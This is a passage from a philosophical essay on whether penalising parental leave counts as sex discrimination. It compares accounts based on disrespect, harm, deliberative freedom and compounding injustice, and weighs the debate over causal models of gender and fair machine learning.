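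Jørgensen and colleagues repair the goal by subtracting the average hours of people with the same leave from each person's hours, which gives *Q* × (*W* − E(*W* | *S*)) for each person hired. Taken literally, this overcorrects, because if hours depend only on leave and chance, the adjusted hours average zero for everybody and the employer has no reason to prefer a good worker to a bad one. Adding back the average for all employees, E(*W*), solves this problem, and the employer still gains nothing from knowing how much leave someone takes.

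Someone must still decide that quality is essential and hours are not. An employer who considered hours essential would find nothing wrong with the original goal. Jørgensen and colleagues base this choice on knowledge of the field and ethical intuition, so their method depends on a moral view about leave that it doesn't supply.

### Disrespect and demeaning treatment

Some moral theories hold that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, Larry Alexander originally thought the disrespect lay in a false belief that some people have less moral worth than others. Few managers who penalise employees for taking leave believe this about mothers. The belief also seems to matter less than Alexander thought. Two scientists might perform the same painful experiments on animals, one believing that animals matter less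 than humans and the other that they matter equally. If animals do matter equally, only the first scientist has a false belief, but the second hardly treats the animals with more respect.

Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it shows disrespect for people as persons. On his account, a decision-maker shows this disrespect by failing to give someone's interests the same weight as other people's. A manager does this by refusing a bonus to mothers who took leave when he would pay it to fathers with the same record. The motive need not be hostile. In Eidelson's view, an employer who fires a woman because women of her age are likely to be absent after a pregnancy discriminates by sex, even if the main aim is to keep every post filled.

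A penalty for anyone who takes leave is harder to judge, because the manager may never think about gender. Eidelson doesn't consider such indirect discrimination to be discrimination in the moral sense, though he accepts that the law may have good reasons to forbid it, such as opening opportunities to disadvantaged groups. The philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks it can be wrong in the way negligence is, because an employer who adopts a rule without asking whom it will hurt gives those people's interests too little weight. This criticism applies to the firm with 200 employees, where the employer could easily see from the records that all ten people who lose the bonus are women.

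Philosophers disagree about whether the manager's deliberations can make the decision wrong. T. M. Scanlon has argued that a person's reasons usually don't affect whether an act is permissible, since rescuing someone from drowning is permissible even if the rescuer only wants a reward. Scanlon makes an exception for discrimination, but Alexander's later view is that a sexist motive reveals a bad character without making the act wrong.

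Deborah Hellman avoids the problem by focusing on an act's public meaning. She argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether it does so depends on the group's history and the power of the person discriminating. Firing someone for the number of syllables in her surname would be odd but not demeaning, unlike firing her for being a woman. By this standard, a penalty for taking parental leave could mark mothers as second-rate workers, whatever the manager intended. That meaning would be less clear in Luxembourg, where most users of parental leave are men.

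Eidelson objects that a social convention has little moral weight of its own. Suppose a tourist who barely speaks the language unknowingly uses a slur. If it hurts nobody and the tourist is not to blame for the mistake, it is hard to see why using the word was wrong. If it does hurt somebody, the harm explains why it was wrong. Andrea Sangiovanni replies that being demeaned can itself be a harm, because people need others to recognise their identity as valuable.

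### Harm and lost freedom

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen attributes the wrong to the harm done, and gives more weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. One missed bonus may matter little, but similar decisions by many employers over a career can leave women with much lower pay and pensions. This account applies as easily to a neutral penalty for taking leave as to a sexist one, because it doesn't depend on what the manager was thinking.

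Lippert-Rasmussen's account has difficulty explaining why discrimination is wrong when it turns out to be harmless. Suppose a sexist employer fires a woman and hides the reason from everyone, and she immediately finds a better-paid job. Most people would still say that the employer wronged her. Lippert-Rasmussen can answer that it is the employer's character that troubles us. A second difficulty is that any single firm contributes very little to inequality between women and men, and correcting the overall pattern may be the state's job.

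Moreau believes that discrimination can wrong people in three ways: by keeping their group in a lower social position, by denying them goods they need to participate in society as equals, and by limiting what she calls deliberative freedom. This is the freedom to make choices about one's life without constantly having to consider the disadvantages of a trait such as one's sex. Where employers penalise leave and mothers take most of it, a woman has to consider the penalty when she chooses an occupation, applies for a job or thinks about having a child. A man who wants children can often leave the problem to his partner. Even women who never take leave lose some of this freedom, because they have to plan around the penalty.

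Moreau thinks people have a right to only some freedoms of this kind. The case for a right is stronger when a restriction reflects other people's assumptions about someone than when it reflects the person's own choices, and it fails if exercising the freedom would set back other people's interests too much. Her account therefore supports a stronger objection to an employer who guesses that a young woman will take leave than to Hardt and Recht's company, which knows what she will choose.

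Critics, including Hellman and Sangiovanni, doubt that lost deliberative freedom is a separate wrong. Whether a trait is always on someone's mind depends on how widely others hold it against her, so the wrong looks like a result of social subordination. For example, a father who is penalised for taking parental leave can often treat the penalty as a consequence of one decision, whereas employers may take a woman's possible leave into account when they hire, promote and pay her.

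### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman, in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, offers a different explanation of why some neutral rules are wrong, namely that they make an earlier injustice worse. If an employer requires a diploma in a place where schools discriminated against Black pupils, the people who lost an education now lose a job as well. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2021), she treats this as a reason against an action, but one that other reasons could outweigh.

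In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman (2020) argues that when a state uses sex to predict something else, courts should find out why sex is a good predictor. If earlier injustice probably explains the correlation, the state should presumptively not use it. Hellman intends this principle to make sense of US constitutional law, which generally forbids using sex as a stand-in for other traits but allows distinctions based on "real differences" between women and men.

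Penalising a woman for taking parental leave can add to an earlier injustice. If discrimination has lowered her pay, her household loses less money when she stays at home than when her partner does, so she takes the leave. An employer who penalises her for it lowers her pay further, which makes her still more likely to be the one who stays at home with the next child. Predicting her hours more accurately would not help, because the employer's forecast is already correct.

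It is harder to establish how much of the link between gender and leave comes from injustice. Some couples would divide leave unequally even if both partners earned the same, because of preference, breastfeeding or custom. Hellman's principle also seems to protect women differently depending on why they take leave. One woman may take it because her employer underpaid her, while another, who earns more than her husband, takes it because she wants to be with the baby. The penalty is the same for both, but only the first woman's leave clearly resulted from an injustice.

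Eidelson's *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) presents a rival view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view holds that indirect discrimination can involve any trait that marks a group as among the worst off, whether or not past discrimination put the group in that position. An analyst who accepts this does not need to work out why mothers take leave, but does need to show that the group is badly off overall, which is easier for low-paid mothers than for well-paid ones.

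### Leave as a choice

An employer might defend penalising people for taking parental leave by saying that, unlike sex or disability, leave is a choice. Parents decide who stays at home and for how long.

Knowing that someone chose an absence doesn't settle whether she should be penalised for it. People can change their religion or get divorced, and most of us still think that penalising employees for their religion or marital status can be discrimination. But the sailor also made a choice, and a smaller bonus seems fair in that case. The answer also depends on what alternatives the person had, and whether penalising the choice makes a disadvantaged group worse off.

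Mothers who take parental leave often have poor alternatives, which weakens an employer's defence that they chose to take it. If the father earns more, splitting leave equally can cost a couple a lot of money, and a penalty for leave gives the lower earner another reason to take all of it. The choice the employer cites is then partly a result of such penalties. The defence is stronger when a couple have equal pay and equal rights to leave, though people around them may still expect the mother to stay at home.

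### The cost of an absence

Absence also burdens an employer, since someone else has to do the work and an employee who is away for three months usually produces less that year. Philosophers disagree about how to describe a rule that puts one group at a disadvantage but is necessary. Suppose a fire department must, for safety, require its firefighters to be at least 5 feet 10 inches tall. Some would say that the rule is not indirect discrimination at all, and others that it is justified indirect discrimination.

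A trait's effect on profits is not enough to justify penalising it. A restaurant with racist customers may lose business if it hires Black waiters, but refusing to hire them is still discrimination. An employer who penalises a worker for a lost month of work can reply that this loss would occur even if everyone behaved well, whereas the restaurant's loss results from its customers' wrongdoing. That distinction is fair, and it means that the size of the penalty matters.

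Suppose a €4,000 bonus rewards a year's work and an employee was away for a quarter of the year. Her absence accounts for €1,000 of the bonus. If the firm refuses to pay the whole bonus, it also withholds €3,000 for work she did, which the cost of her absence does not justify. Moreau observes in *Faces of Inequality* that failing to pay women for the full value of their work can violate a right they have independently of any comparison with men.

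The other €1,000 is harder to judge. If the firm deducts it, parents bear the cost of leave, and mothers bear most of it. If the firm pays it anyway, the owners or other employees bear the cost, which a company with five employees may find hard to absorb. That difficulty looks like a better argument for sharing the cost through taxes or social insurance than for charging it to mothers, but this doesn't help an employer who has to decide before such a scheme exists. Moreau limits deliberative freedom where it would set back others' interests too much, and this limit may then allow a small firm to make a deduction that a large one could not justify.

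### Men who take the same leave

Once the law allows fathers to take the leave, a firm can point out that it refuses them the bonus too. For Eidelson this is a serious defence, since a manager who gives men's and women's interests the same weight disrespects neither group. It is a much weaker answer to the objections based on harm, freedom or earlier injustice, because refusing two men the bonus does not restore the money or the freedom of the ten women.

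Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, gives three arguments that a defender of the penalty could use. First, a disadvantage in one area is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. Second, justice also concerns individuals, and group averages can hide differences between them, for example between a highly paid mother and a poor father who both lose a bonus. Third, if unequal results for groups were unjust in themselves, only strict equality would be just. A firm could then reduce injustice by withholding bonuses from ten men chosen by lot, even though this would help nobody.

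The last argument counts against the view that only equal rates matter, but none of the accounts above depends on that view. The first argument depends on the facts, and its condition is unlikely to hold in a society where mothers earn and save much less than fathers. The second argument is the strongest. It suggests that the penalty may wrong some mothers more than others, and that a poor father's loss deserves attention too.

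Some theories hold that only disadvantaged groups can suffer indirect discrimination. Under these theories, a rule that penalises parental leave wrongs a mother who takes it, but a father penalised by the same rule has no complaint of indirect discrimination. Philosophers disagree about similar cases, such as a short man who loses his job under a height requirement that mainly excludes women. EU law avoids the problem by protecting leave itself, which gives both parents the same claim.

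### Where pregnancy differs

A couple can divide shared leave differently, but a woman can avoid a penalty for absence around a birth only by not giving birth, so the defence that she chose to be absent is much weaker. The defence that men are treated the same way fails unless the employer describes her absence in terms that also cover men, such as "time off for medical reasons". The cost defence is also more limited, because recovery takes weeks, whereas shared leave can last a year or more.

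Hellman's principle, by contrast, gives a clearer objection to penalising a long shared leave than to penalising pregnancy, although European courts protect pregnancy more strongly. Biology explains why only women are away to recover from birth, so there may be no earlier injustice for the employer to compound. One could argue that leaving women to bear the burden of births on which everyone depends is already an injustice, but that claim needs its own defence. Moreau's account and Hellman's earlier one explain the protection of pregnancy more directly, since a woman has to plan around this burden because of her sex, and employers have often held pregnancy against women.

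### Leave as part of gender

These theories treat gender and leave as separate but linked. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If they are right, an analyst who separates the effect of sex from the effect of its consequences makes a conceptual mistake.

They challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a mechanism one could change without disturbing the others. In the graph of gender, leave and bonus, modularity lets an analyst imagine that men and women take the same leave while managers respond to gender as before. The analyst needs this assumption to separate direct from indirect effects.

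Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first use religion to show how the modularity assumption can fail. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Mass on Sunday". If modularity held, we could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for every Catholic and still expect "Catholic" to mean the same and have the same other effects. But Mass helps make Catholicism what it is, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule, so the relation is constitutive rather than causal. Mass is still a Catholic practice even though an individual Catholic can skip it for years and remain a Catholic.

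They think sex works similarly. In the Berkeley admissions case, more men than women applied to study subjects such as mathematics, and people associated mathematics with men. On their view, both facts are part of what being a man or a woman means in that society. Their argument has five steps:

1. A causal model can separate the direct and indirect effects of sex only if it is modular.
2. Modularity requires sex to keep its meaning and its other effects when the analyst changes, for example, which subjects women choose.
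3. As a social status, sex partly consists of patterns such as these.
4. Changing the patterns therefore changes what sex is, and we have no reason to expect its other effects to stay the same.
5. The distinction between direct and indirect effects therefore cannot tell us what counts as sex discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the third step by comparing sex with attached earlobes. A university official who rejects applicants with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this seems different from sex discrimination because earlobes have no social significance. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and into other careers, rejecting them would become discrimination in the usual sense. They conclude that a group can suffer this kind of wrong only if social practices help make it the group it is.

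The earlobe example shows that we need to understand social practices before we can explain the wrong, but it doesn't show that those practices are part of sex. Pouring away drinking water is worse in a drought, but the drought is not part of the water. In the same way, sex could be a bodily trait that matters morally because of how society treats the people who have it.

A causal modeller can also accept much of the fourth step without accepting the third. Managers may react differently to a father's leave once many fathers take it, for instance because it no longer seems unusual. The modeller can represent this by adding the share of fathers who take leave as another cause of the managers' reactions. In Québec, where leave for fathers went from unusual to normal, the modeller could describe the change this way without deciding whether the meaning of fatherhood had changed too.

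Judea Pearl answered a related criticism from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist James Heckman by saying that an analyst may imagine changing one mechanism even if nobody can do so in practice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the difficulty with sex is conceptual. If you remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, what remains is not water, and you cannot assume that it will behave like water.

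### Gender at two levels of description

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) grant that race and gender may be constituted by social facts but deny that this rules out causal models. They compare race with colour. Suppose a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. We can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red, and both explanations are causal.

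A single model with separate variables for "red" and "crimson" would violate modularity, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson. The solution is to use two models, a detailed one with shades and a simpler one with only broad colours. A mapping between them, called an alignment, assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing the shade and then translating the result into the simpler model gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. This alignment is consistent because the bird ignores the difference between shades.

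For gender, the detailed model could contain a person's body, name, clothes and work history, while the simpler model could contain a single variable for gender. Changing gender then means changing some of the details that make it up. No one can change gender and those details independently, but modularity only has to hold within each model. The fifth step of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument therefore doesn't follow, even if the third step is true.

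Others have defended race and sex as causes by changing what the experiment is about. Greiner and Rubin propose studying the employer's perception of race, which an experimenter can alter with a name on a CV. Mossé and colleagues answer that if names and schools help constitute race, they will be just as entangled in the perception of race. Weinberger suggests treating a name as a signal of race rather than part of it. Mossé and colleagues think this amounts to giving up the view that social facts constitute race, and a name may also change how an employer reads the rest of the CV. Their own approach builds on Sen and Wasow's description of race as a bundle of elements, some of which a researcher can vary.

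Weinberger is more persuasive in arguing that researchers can study the effects of race or sex without being able to change either. Researchers cannot force people to smoke, for example, but they can still learn what smoking does by comparing similar smokers and non-smokers. This method still requires someone to decide which people are similar.

Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which comparison to use. Suppose an experimenter sends a male and a female actor with identical CVs to job interviews, both wearing skirts and makeup. One could say that the actors differ only in gender, or that one is a woman who follows the usual gender norms and the other is a man who breaks them. Either comparison may be useful, but choosing between them requires a moral judgment about who deserves equal treatment.

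This leaves room for an objection that Hu raised in 2025, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a threat of circularity. To ask whether a woman would have been treated the same way if she were a man, we first have to decide which facts connected with her sex to keep. That decision may depend on what we already count as sex discrimination. In the leave case, we can get opposite answers depending on whether we keep her leave or remove it. Mossé and colleagues make the choice explicit, which helps people argue about it, but they don't derive it from anything more basic.

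### The ten-point gap again

Women at the firm are ten percentage points less likely than men to get a bonus. An analyst who treats leave as an effect of gender attributes five of those points directly to gender and five to leave. The firm can then argue that the five points attributed to leave are a response to absence, not to gender.

If taking leave is part of gender, this split no longer separates gender from something else, but the analyst can still compare men with different groups of women.

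| Comparison with men | Difference in the chance of a bonus |
|---|---|
| Women without leave | −5 points |
| Women who took leave | −55 points |
| All the firm's women | −10 points |

The average of ten points describes neither group of women well. In the terms used by Mossé and colleagues, the alignment between the detailed facts and the simple categories "man" and "woman" is far from causally consistent, because different ways of being a woman at this firm have very different effects. Mossé and colleagues deal with a similar problem in a case about sexual orientation by dividing men and women according to whether they conform to gender norms. Here, the analyst could use three categories: men, women who took leave and women who did not.

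The firm can then no longer defend the 55-point difference by saying it concerns leave and therefore not gender. It can still argue that the cost of absence justifies some of the difference, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim that every decision that acts on sex is wrong. On the constitutive view, a bonus for returning mothers would act on gender just as a penalty does, and it would take a moral theory to distinguish the two.

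Mossé and colleagues add a second kind of causal question. Suppose parents forbid a girl called Oona to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether they would have let her watch it if she had been an adult, or if society had different expectations of children. Similarly, we can ask whether a woman who lost her bonus would have got it if she had been a man, or if people did not expect mothers to look after babies.

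We cannot answer the second question from the firm's records, because it concerns a different society. Comparing countries such as Japan and Sweden might help, but they differ in much more than their expectations of mothers. The question is still worth asking, especially about fathers. A firm that refuses the bonus to a father on leave may treat him exactly as it treats a mother with the same record, but he may still lose the money because his managers see caring for a baby as women's work.
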